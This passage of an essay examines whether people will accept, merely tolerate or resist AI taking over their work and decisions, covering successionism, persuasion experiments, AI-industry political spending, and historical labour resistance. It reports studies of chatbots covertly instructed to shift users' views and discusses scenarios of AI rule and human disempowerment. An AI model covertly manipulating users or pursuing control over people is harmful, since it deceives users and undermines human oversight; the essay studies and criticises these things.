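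Both may be looking for the answer in the wrong place, because a line between tasks and authority can move after someone has sincerely drawn it. The law professor Thomas Smith describes how in the abstract of his paper "The Death of Judgment?", which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). He assumes that a machine's advice is better than the decision-maker's own judgment, so following it is usually rational. Suppose an AI recommends a sentence to a judge in every case, and she has to explain her decision only if she departs from it. After 20 years, she signs nearly every recommendation and is no longer much good at setting a sentence herself, so the AI in effect decides, even though the law still gives her the authority.

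The philosopher Immanuel Kant blamed people's dependence on others' judgment partly on a lack of courage, and urged them to think for themselves. Smith argues that this explanation doesn't fit the judge, who was right each time she deferred to the AI. Telling her to be braver would lead her to make worse decisions. A court could instead require a written reason for every sentence, or have judges decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation. These measures would take time and might reduce accuracy.

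Amodei's distinction also leaves most of the question of irrelevance unanswered, because a country could keep every political decision in human hands while AI did all the paid work. Wang and Altman rejected a handover of society, but they did not promise that anyone would still need human labour either. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) applies the objection from legitimacy to the replacement of human labour. It argues that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with building machines to replace people, since nobody voted for that and nobody would. Lovely is plainly right that nobody voted for it, but whether nobody would is uncertain, because people approve of automating many individual jobs. If citizens' political power also depends partly on their usefulness, as the argument about gradual disempowerment holds, people who could still vote but were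 no longer needed for work might not keep control of their government for long.

### Resigned to it

The executives' denials suggest they expect the public to refuse an open handover. Mills says some AI leaders complain privately that talk of giving up decisions feeds a backlash. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, has already told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". But people in the industry may be preparing for a handover they don't want.

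Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave this attitude its name in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from his October lecture at Harvard. A note in the essay says the views are his own. He told the audience that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He later told Mills that some people do think it is good.

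Ball despises the consensus and thinks it has a poor record. If someone who held it five or ten years ago had been told what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is fair evidence that insiders overestimate how fast AI displaces people, but little evidence about an AI that could do everything better than people can. Ball concedes that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people, society might have to give up many basic principles of liberalism.

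Teslo describes a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and accepts what Ball rejects. He told her that once superintelligence arrives, "which we cannot stop at this point", he sees no option other than permanent rule by an AI that he hopes will be benevolent. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thought it much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die.

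This is pure acquiescence, except that he is helping to bring the change about, unlike the translator who takes post-editing work. He has already ruled out not building the AI, so he compares AI rule only with extinction, and almost any future looks acceptable beside that.

According to Mowshowitz, Teslo told The New York Times that some people in San Francisco, apparently AI developers, want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. They resemble the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok at once. Mowshowitz also quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, who says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations succeed by betting on AI and end up giving more and more of themselves to it.

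Mowshowitz thinks most company leaders know that a handover would be unwelcome but have nothing better to offer. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using trustworthy AIs to monitor the rest and keep people in control. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz considers every alternative worse than a handover except not building superintelligent AI.

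It is hard to say how common the resigned developer's attitude is. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote about him. Williams reports that she has estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and that she thinks the share is higher inside the companies. Her estimate is one observer's impression, and it may count both people who look forward to AI rule and people who merely no longer expect anything else. Others in the field, including the safety researcher Jan Leike, openly reject handover.

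### Machines as heirs

Successionists would accept a future without humans, so they don't need to show that AI would look after people. They give several reasons for accepting such a future.

The roboticist Hans Moravec thinks of future machines as descendants, calling them "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form". Parents pass on knowledge and culture as well as genes, and he thinks machines could inherit the knowledge and culture without the genes. He is therefore less alarmed than many people by the prospect of machines surpassing us, much as a mother might be pleased that her daughter is cleverer than she is.

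Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and error), also compares AI to children. In a remark that Kulveit quotes, he says people guide and teach their children without trying to control them for ever, and in the end "they grow into their own beings". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he also argued that succession is inevitable. His reasons were that no single authority decides for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most power over time. He concluded that the future belongs to AI or to enhanced humans, and suggested that people could choose to be proud of it.

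Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, wants any AI that takes over to be a "worthy successor", so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. In his view, an AI that fell short of this standard would not deserve to take over. He also sees such a successor as a goal. He imagines a being "above man as man is above rodents", and thinks it would be a poor ending for life on Earth never to get beyond apes like us.

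Elon Musk has used a bleaker image, according to Teslo, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. Teslo notes that Musk first took an interest in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page.

Comparing AI to children makes succession feel familiar but obscures important differences. Parents die whatever their children do, whereas AI might push out people who would otherwise have lived, along with their actual children. Kulveit points out that most people want their own children to inherit the future, which leaves force and trickery as the main ways to bring succession about. Moravec regards a machine as his heir, but that doesn't give it any claim on the rest of humanity.

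Even if all four steps of Sutton's argument are right, they show that succession will happen, not that it should. The prediction is also open to doubt. The most intelligent people don't generally run the world now, though the gap between people and a superintelligence might be so large that this is weak evidence.

Faggella's view depends on whether AI can have experiences that matter morally. If it can't, replacing humanity would leave a universe of clever machines with nobody to enjoy it. Even if AI can have such experiences, people would not have to disappear for it to exist, however wonderful its existence might be, because the universe has plenty of room for both. Kulveit adds that people understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk an irreversible mistake about them. He also thinks successionists tend to defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable,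 then move to the much bolder claim that whatever succession happens by default would be good.

### Why the belief might spread anyway

Successionism doesn't seem to be popular, even in San Francisco. Kulveit expects it to spread for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. An idea can catch on because it makes accurate predictions or helps people cooperate. It can also catch on because it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, and AI causes a lot of that discomfort.

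An engineer may know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic and still spend his days making it more capable. He feels guilty because he wants to think of himself as a good man. If he takes AI's progress seriously, he may also grieve for skills and achievements that will stop mattering, including his own. He dreads the possibility that everyone will die. He also grew up believing that technology makes life better, and he doesn't want to end up on the losing side of history.

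Successionism can relieve all of this. If the machines are worthy heirs, the engineer is a hero, he can feel something like a parent's pride at becoming obsolete, and human extinction is no longer the end of everything that matters. He could also reassure himself with less drastic ideas, such as that the risk is low or that it is best for responsible people to build the technology first. Kulveit considers such justifications more common than successionism.

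People already make arguments for accepting replacement by AI. Some dwell on human cruelty, which makes our replacement seem less of a loss. Others extend the case against racism and cruelty to animals so that preferring humans to machines seems bigoted. Still others present AI's triumph as historically inevitable. AI systems may spread such ideas too, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can lead people to defend it. But developers have an incentive to make their products seem harmless and contented, so Kulveit considers the overall effect unclear.

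He predicts that the pressure to adopt such beliefs will be greatest among people close to AI development, and will grow as more powerful AI approaches. The remarks Teslo overheard in San Francisco fit this prediction, but they could have other explanations. People who already find machines inspiring may be more likely to take jobs building them, or insiders may understand the future better.

Explaining why a belief appeals to people does not refute it. A surgeon who earns more by operating has a motive to think that you need an operation, but you may still need one. Her motive is a reason to get a second opinion. Similarly, if people would accept successionism whether or not it was true, the number who accept it is poor evidence for it, but its critics still have to answer the arguments for it. Someone could also give an unflattering explanation of why people fear AI, which is that it lets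 them feel they know a terrible secret and might save the world. For most of his essay, Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true, and he gives his reasons for thinking it false separately.

His account may matter most outside the laboratories. Few people will ever feel guilty about building AI, but anyone who loses a trade to it could feel the grief. The French translator disliked her new work and would have gone back to the old arrangement the same day. If she came to believe that the machines deserved the future, she might stop wanting to go back. She would then endorse the new arrangement, even though her work and pay under it had stayed the same.

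## Persuasion: what can change people's minds

Persuasion is a deliberate attempt to change what people believe or how they feel about something. The French translator's agency is trying to persuade her if it sends her a brochure that calls post-editing the future of the profession. Convenience and attachment can also change people's views, but nobody has to intend it. The translator might warm to AI without anyone persuading her, because it writes her awkward emails.

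In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot does some of both if it makes honest arguments but hides that its owner told it to make them.

### Who would persuade people, and of what

AI companies have a motive to persuade the public, because they need customers, sites for data centres and favourable laws. Governments might want their citizens to accept automation for fear of falling behind other countries. Both could use AI systems to persuade people, and these systems talk to far more people than any team of campaigners could. In May 2025, after a change to its instructions, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was too clumsy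 to persuade many people, but a subtler change might go unnoticed.

A campaign to win acceptance of AI could claim that AI is safe, that it is inevitable, or that people who lose their jobs will still be paid, but it is unlikely to argue openly for making people irrelevant. These messages would produce different kinds of acceptance. A mother who objects to a robot nanny because she thinks it is unsafe may come to want one if she is convinced otherwise. A union that becomes convinced that automation is inevitable acquiesces because it sees less point in fighting, even though it likes automation no better than before. The promise of an income might satisfy a truck driver who worries about his wages, but not one who wants to be needed.

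A campaign could also argue that people won't become irrelevant. Klein's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* gives economists' reasons for doubting that they will, chiefly that lower prices raise demand and that customers often want to deal with a person. The number of accountants, for example, quadrupled in the 40 years after the first electronic spreadsheet. This argument may turn out to be right, but people who believe it have stopped expecting irrelevance rather than accepted it, and they could still object if the prediction failed.

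### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

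The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
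| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but any improvement in their results was not statistically significant.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down.

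The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims a group of persuaders made was a better predictor of how far it moved opinion than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell which partners were making things up. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that AI could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the AI to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. So a false message that AI is safe could persuade people, at least until someone corrected it.

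Geoff Tomaino's experiments suggest that people resist an argument less when they think it comes from an AI. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), he describes telling some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, though an AI wrote all the replies. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in challenging it. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people would probably argue harder about their own jobs.

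AI can also change what people do. In another of Hackenburg's experiments, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21p, while professional canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased it by 7p.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When the researchers asked 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

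### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Hackenburg's participants were paid to take part in a study. Outside a study, people have to start the conversation themselves and stay in it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this matters.

Researchers built a chatbot similar to popular ones and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

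The open conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034). When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a referendum, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

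Covert argument had so little effect partly because the chatbot seldom made it. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did encounter it also changed their views little, perhaps because the chatbot only mentioned it in passing. Participants rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

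A company that wants to change minds will therefore struggle, because users can recognise an open argument and leave, while a hidden one has to be so brief that it achieves little. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the world at large.

Work may be a partial exception. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but a translator whose rates are falling might well ask one what to do. She would have started the conversation and would want a long answer. If the chatbot's owner had instructed it to present automation as unstoppable, she could get something close to the open argument without realising it was an argument. Only about 1.8% of conversations in the experiment concerned economic problems, but that share could rise if AI displaced more workers.

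In a smaller test, Velez and colleagues tried to improve people's opinions of social media. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss it with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. The favourable version improved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the improvement was still 0.10 three weeks later. So a chatbot can somewhat improve people's opinions of a familiar product when they have a reason to discuss it.

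### From an opinion to a way of life

The participants in these experiments mostly judged public policies, and none were asked to accept becoming irrelevant. Changing an answer had no consequences for them. Someone whose support for a policy rises ten points in a survey may still refuse to give up her job for it.

The experiment on basic income comes closest, because the policy could compensate people who lose work. But a person can support the payment and oppose automation. A warehouse worker might vote for $1,500 a month and then use the money to stay on strike longer. Argument can also weaken support for compensation. The open conversation moved supporters away from basic income by 0.42 standard deviations, and moved opponents towards it by only 0.22. A campaign could convince people that they would be paid, then lose their support if another campaign convinced them that the payments were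 unaffordable.

Persuasion may also be better at creating doubt than enthusiasm. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to make them more confident failed. If the same holds for views about automation, AI could make opponents of automation less sure of their views without making anyone keener on it. People would then be more likely to go along with automation than to support it.

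Another difficulty is that irrelevance would last for the rest of a person's life, whereas about 85% of AI's effect on opinion had disappeared within a year. A company could repeat the argument, but nobody knows how much of the effect repetition would sustain. Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign that covert argument worked better as the weeks passed, but most of their participants heard it only a few times.

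People would also check the message against their own lives. If self-driving cars really are safe, every uneventful journey supports the claim. If an agency tells the translator that AI will bring her more work and none comes, well-chosen facts are unlikely to convince her for long. A claim that automation is inevitable is harder to check, because each job lost seems to confirm it.

On the other hand, these experiments may understate how persuasive AI could be. They mostly used systems older than the best ones now available, and no participant had spent years confiding in the AI that tried to persuade them. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening might take its word over a canvasser's or his daughter's. His attachment would make him easier to persuade, though it wouldn't change his mind by itself.

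### Telling managers about lost jobs

In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) tested messages about automation on about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned each manager to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI makes workers more productive, another summarised evidence that AI displaces them, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

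The video about productivity had no significant effect on average. Most managers already liked AI, and over 70% expected their teams to use more of it, so they may have learned little. The video did make managers whose teams seldom used AI more willing to argue for it, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The video about job losses had a large effect in the other direction, making managers 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less inclined to adopt AI or argue for it. About two thirds of them were less inclined to do so than the average manager who had watched the neutral video, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. They also saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI.

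The managers also planned to employ slightly fewer people, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and became no more willing to argue for hiring or against layoffs. This suggests they became more cautious in general, rather than more protective of their staff. If other employers reacted the same way, warnings about job losses could slow the spread of AI and still leave fewer jobs for people.

The managers reported only their intentions, just after watching the video. A manager whose competitors are cutting costs with AI may adopt it anyway. Even so, the result counts against the idea that talk of mass job losses makes people give in. These managers had some power to choose, and hearing about displacement made them less keen on AI.

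### Softer words, inevitability and promises

Friis and Riley found that the Americans they surveyed overwhelmingly supported AI that assists workers and were far less willing to have it replace them. This gives companies a reason to describe automation as "augmentation." But the survey compared different uses of AI rather than different names for the same use, so it doesn't show that an accountant would welcome software that did most of her job if her employer called it an assistant. Even if the name persuaded her at first, she might change her mind when her colleagues began to leave.

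The video in the managers' experiment said that AI could displace workers, which leaves room to prevent it, so that experiment did not test a claim of inevitability either. Workers in Jacobs's survey who felt threatened by AI asked for less money to quit, but that was only a correlation. Telling people they have no choice can also make them angry.

Velez and colleagues measured whether people supported a payment, not whether the promise of one made them accept losing their work. To test the effect of a promise, a researcher could tell a random half of the workers at a firm about to automate that they would keep their full salary for life, and compare how many in each half fought the plan. The test would work only if the workers believed the promise.

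### What the industry has tried

The AI industry has spent heavily on both sides of the American political fight over AI regulation. In August 2025 it gained its first big super PAC, Leading the Future. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has had significant backing from Anthropic.

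Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from campaign finance records that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

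After that, AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the November election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the most expensive of these, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altogether, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together and found that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

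Many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost even without a backlash against AI, in an election where Democrats won control of Congress. But voter anger over data centres helped the Democrats, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Build American AI, a nonprofit in the same network as Leading the Future, has spent tens of millions of dollars trying to change what the public thinks, rather than to elect friendly politicians. In one post, quoted in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026), it tries to win people over by promising them work, saying that "Data centers are not evil" and describing them as "job providers".

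Meanwhile, executives who sell AI have been telling the public something different. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expects AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Klein could see a billboard from his office window that read "Stop Hiring Humans". The billboard was presumably meant for employers, and some of the predictions may have been meant for investors, but they reached voters too. If ordinary workers react even somewhat as the managers did, such statements could undo a lot of expensive advertising. OpenAI, by contrast, has proposed a 32-hour week, so that AI would give people more leisure instead of putting them out of work.

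Public opinion has not moved in the industry's favour. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and by October most Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Opinion might have been worse without the campaigns, since people were also reading about layoffs and seeing data centres being built nearby. The campaigns asked voters to accept data centres and light regulation, partly for the sake of jobs. Many voters refused, although this was much less than asking them to accept their own irrelevance.

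## Resistance: what people do when they refuse

To resist a change successfully, people need some power over those who want it. In November 2026, American voters rejected several candidates whom the AI industry had backed, and they needed only a ballot and a state that counted it. The French translator would need more than that to stop her agencies from replacing her, because they will do it unless she can make it costly for them. People keep several kinds of power only while others need their work.

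### What each kind of refusal needs

| Form of resistance | How it applies pressure | What people need | Once nobody needs their labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Removes the people who make the laws | Fair elections and a state that obeys them | Works if the state still obeys |
| Bargaining | Trades consent for better terms | Something the other side wants | Works only if they have something else to offer |
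| Striking | Stops production | Work that nobody else can quickly do | Fails |
| Boycotting | Cuts sales | Money, and something else to buy | Works if they have another income |
| Suing, or fighting a permit | Makes a project unlawful or slow | A law on their side and officials who enforce it | Works if officials still enforce it |
| Sabotage | Damages machines or spoils work | Access, and willingness to risk punishment | Works only where they can reach the machines |

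Boycotts are easy to join but hard to sustain. In April 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo said it would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do, and angry users posted about deleting the app. That summer Duolingo still had about 40% more daily users than a year earlier. The boycotters were giving up something they liked for contractors they had never met. If AI made them economically irrelevant themselves, they would have a stronger motive to boycott but less spending to withhold, since without wages they would depend on others for money.

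### Why strikes could stop working

A strike succeeds when the employer would lose more by holding out than by giving in. When train drivers stop work, the trains stop and the company loses money. If the company had driverless trains, a strike would hurt only the drivers. By this argument, workers lose the power to resist replacement just when they need it most. Justine Bateman made the same point during the Hollywood strikes of 2023, when she said that the unions would not have leverage again.

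Workers could lose that power well before AI can do their whole job. Suppose a company earns $1 million a week, its staff can afford to strike for ten weeks, and their demand would cost it $4 million. Without AI, the strike would cost the company $10 million, so giving in would be cheaper. If AI could keep half the business running, the strike would cost $5 million, and giving in would still be cheaper. If AI could keep just over 60% running, the strike would cost less than the demand, and the company could wait it out even though almost 40% of the work would still need people.

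The calculation assumes that half the work produces half the output, which is often untrue. If AI did everything in a hospital's operating theatres except the anaesthetics, a few anaesthetists could close all of them by refusing to work. Partial automation can therefore increase a few people's leverage while everyone else loses theirs.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best AI researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that they use their leverage over their employers. Researchers and other staff say they helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Their leverage has limits, since OpenAI also fired three employees for allegedly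 mishandling sensitive information. The researchers are also trying to build AI that can do AI research, which would end the scarcity that gives them leverage.

People who keep their leverage don't have to use it for anyone else. The anaesthetists might settle for a large pay rise and leave the nurses to resist alone. Park and Tegmark's model predicts that resistance divided in this way will lose.

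### Power that doesn't come from work

Retired people are a good test of the leverage argument, because they can't strike. British governments have still raised the state pension by at least 2.5% every year since 2011, and few politicians dare to suggest stopping, because pensioners vote in large numbers. So people can do well in a democracy even when nobody needs their labour.

Pensioners show that a group can keep its power without working, but not that a whole population could. Most workers expect to draw a pension one day, so they have a reason to vote for pensions too. The civil servants who pay pensions and the judges who would hear complaints are also people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that no longer relied on people for taxes or staff could ignore them more easily.

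Courts can help people who have no other leverage. A novelist whose publisher has stopped returning her calls can still sue an AI company for copying her books. But she needs a law that favours her, and legislatures can change laws. Courts are also slow, so she may lose her income before she wins.

Residents can also resist AI by opposing local permits for data centres. The computers that run AI need land, electricity and often water in a particular place, and a few hundred residents can pack the council meeting that decides whether they get them. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a huge data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city. Local opposition can keep a data centre out of one town, but another place will usually accept it unless many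 refuse at once.

People can resort to violence without anyone's permission. In Chandler, Arizona, people attacked Waymo's self-driving cars at least two dozen times in the two years after the company began testing there in 2017. They threw rocks and tried to run the cars off the road. Waymo later opened a public taxi service in the area. Scattered attacks like these cost a rich company little, and organised violence gives the state a reason to respond with greater force.

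### The Luddites

The most famous attempt to stop machines by force began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The Luddites were textile workers who took their name from Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice said to have smashed two knitting frames. Many of them operated machines for a living, although "Luddite" now means anyone who dislikes technology. They objected to manufacturers who used particular machines to get round the customs of the trade.

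Luddites in Nottinghamshire broke the wide frames that produced cheap, inferior lace and stockings. Weavers in Lancashire attacked steam-powered looms that threatened their wages. The Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, had the most to fear, because shearing frames threatened to put most of them out of work. Some Luddites also petitioned for higher minimum wages and an end to child labour. Better terms might have satisfied many of them, though probably not the croppers.

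The Luddites drilled on the moors at night, raided workshops, held demonstrations and sent manufacturers threatening letters. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in small workshops scattered across the countryside, where a large strike was hard to organise, and the law banned unions. Breaking knitting frames was another way to make employers lose money.

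The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight in Portugal in 1808. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. That year a group of Luddites in Yorkshire murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. One of them informed on the others, and the authorities hanged three men. At a mass trial in York in January 1813, the government charged more than 60 people, many of whom had no connection with the Luddites. It hanged some of those convicted and transported others to penal colonies. The movement soon collapsed, though there were a few attacks as late as 1816.

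The croppers failed to stop the machines. The historian E. P. Thompson quotes figures showing that the number of mechanically worked shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then, 1,170 of 3,378 shearmen were out of work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

The Luddites failed mainly because the state was willing to kill them, the middle and upper classes supported the state, and hardly any Luddites could vote. The leverage argument doesn't explain this defeat very well, because manufacturers still needed plenty of workers in 1812, just not the Luddites on their terms.

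Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830 did better. The government punished them harshly too, but Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in their history of the riots that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The machines had saved farmers little money, because labour was cheap in winter and parishes had to support the men the machines displaced. This suggests that sabotage can work when owners gain little from a machine. Owners of an AI that could replace most workers would gain enormously from it, so they would tolerate a lot of damage.

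### The dockworkers' bargain

In the 1950s, the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast, led by Harry Bridges, could close every major port from San Diego to Seattle. It used that power to defend work rules that limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once and sometimes required more men than a job needed. Employers wanted to end the rules and bring in machinery.

Bridges and other leaders thought they could delay the machines but not stop them forever, so they offered to accept them in exchange for compensation while the union still had bargaining power. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, employers gained much more freedom to change how men worked. In return, they promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of machinery, and paid about $5 million a year into a fund. The fund guaranteed the men's weekly earnings if machines reduced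 their work, and gave a long-serving man $7,920 when he retired, more than a typical American family earned in a year. Members approved the deal by about two to one.

The ports became far more productive. Trade grew so fast, partly because of the Vietnam War, that the union never needed the earnings guarantee. But employers got most of the gain and, according to the economist Paul Hartman, saved several times what they paid. By 1971 many dockworkers thought they had accepted too little in the deal, especially as shipping containers spread, and they went on strike for more than four months.

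The agreement is probably the best precedent for people who hope that workers will accept automation in exchange for a fair share of the proceeds. Most of the men voted for it, and it protected them. But it did little for people with partial registration, or for those who would have become dockworkers later and had no vote on the union's decision to give up future jobs.

The deal also required the dockworkers to trust that the employers would keep paying, but they could close the ports again if the payments stopped. If AI could do all the work, people who accepted a similar deal might have no way to punish an owner who stopped paying. They would need a law requiring the payments and enough political power to keep that law in place.

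After a three-day strike in October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a contract that bars fully automated terminals and ties some new equipment to extra jobs. Machines could have done much of their work, since automated terminals were already running in other countries, but a port can't install automated cranes during a strike. Workers' leverage depends on how quickly an employer can bring in a replacement, as well as on whether one exists. Software can be installed much faster than a crane, so workers it can replace may have less leverage than the dockworkers did.

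### The Hollywood writers

A screenwriter's work is closer to what AI can do now. In May 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the American screenwriters' union, went on strike over pay, staffing and AI. It wanted the studios to agree to a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts or supply source material, and on training AI on its members' work, according to Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023). The studios refused and suggested annual meetings to discuss the technology instead, according to National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023). The strike ended on 27 September, and 99% of the members who voted approved the new contract, according to Michigan Public (2023).

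The contract protects writers' pay and credit without banning AI. Nothing AI writes counts as literary material, so a studio that hires a person to rewrite an AI screenplay must treat that person as the first writer instead of paying the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. They can't make writers use AI, but writers may choose to if the studio agrees. The union kept only the right to argue that training AI on writers' work is already illegal, according to its guide for members, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. These terms remove much of the saving from giving a writer an AI first draft, but they don't oblige a studio to make as many programmes as before.

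In 2026 the writers reached a deal within weeks, which PBS's *Screenwriters union reaches four-year tentative agreement with Hollywood studios* describes as a "stark contrast" to 2023. The deal keeps all the AI terms and adds one. If a studio licenses writers' scripts, or films and programmes based on them, to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the union, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers (WGA). The new term does not guarantee writers a share of the money. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The actors' union also won more protection from AI in 2026 without striking, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91% of its voting members approved.

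Under the writers' deal, the studios will also put a projected $280 million in new money into the union's health fund, so Bateman was too pessimistic about leverage, at least for the next round. But the fund needed rescuing partly because a shrinking industry had fewer jobs, and members will have to pay more for their cover. The World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) calls the two contracts "a coordinated betrayal by union bureaucracies". The site is hostile to union leaders in general, and a 90% yes vote suggests that most writers disagree. Some may have voted yes because they couldn't afford another strike, which would be acquiescence.

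It is too early to say whether the AI terms have saved any jobs. Hollywood was cutting back for other reasons, and a fall in the number of writers doesn't show how many more would have lost their jobs without the contract.

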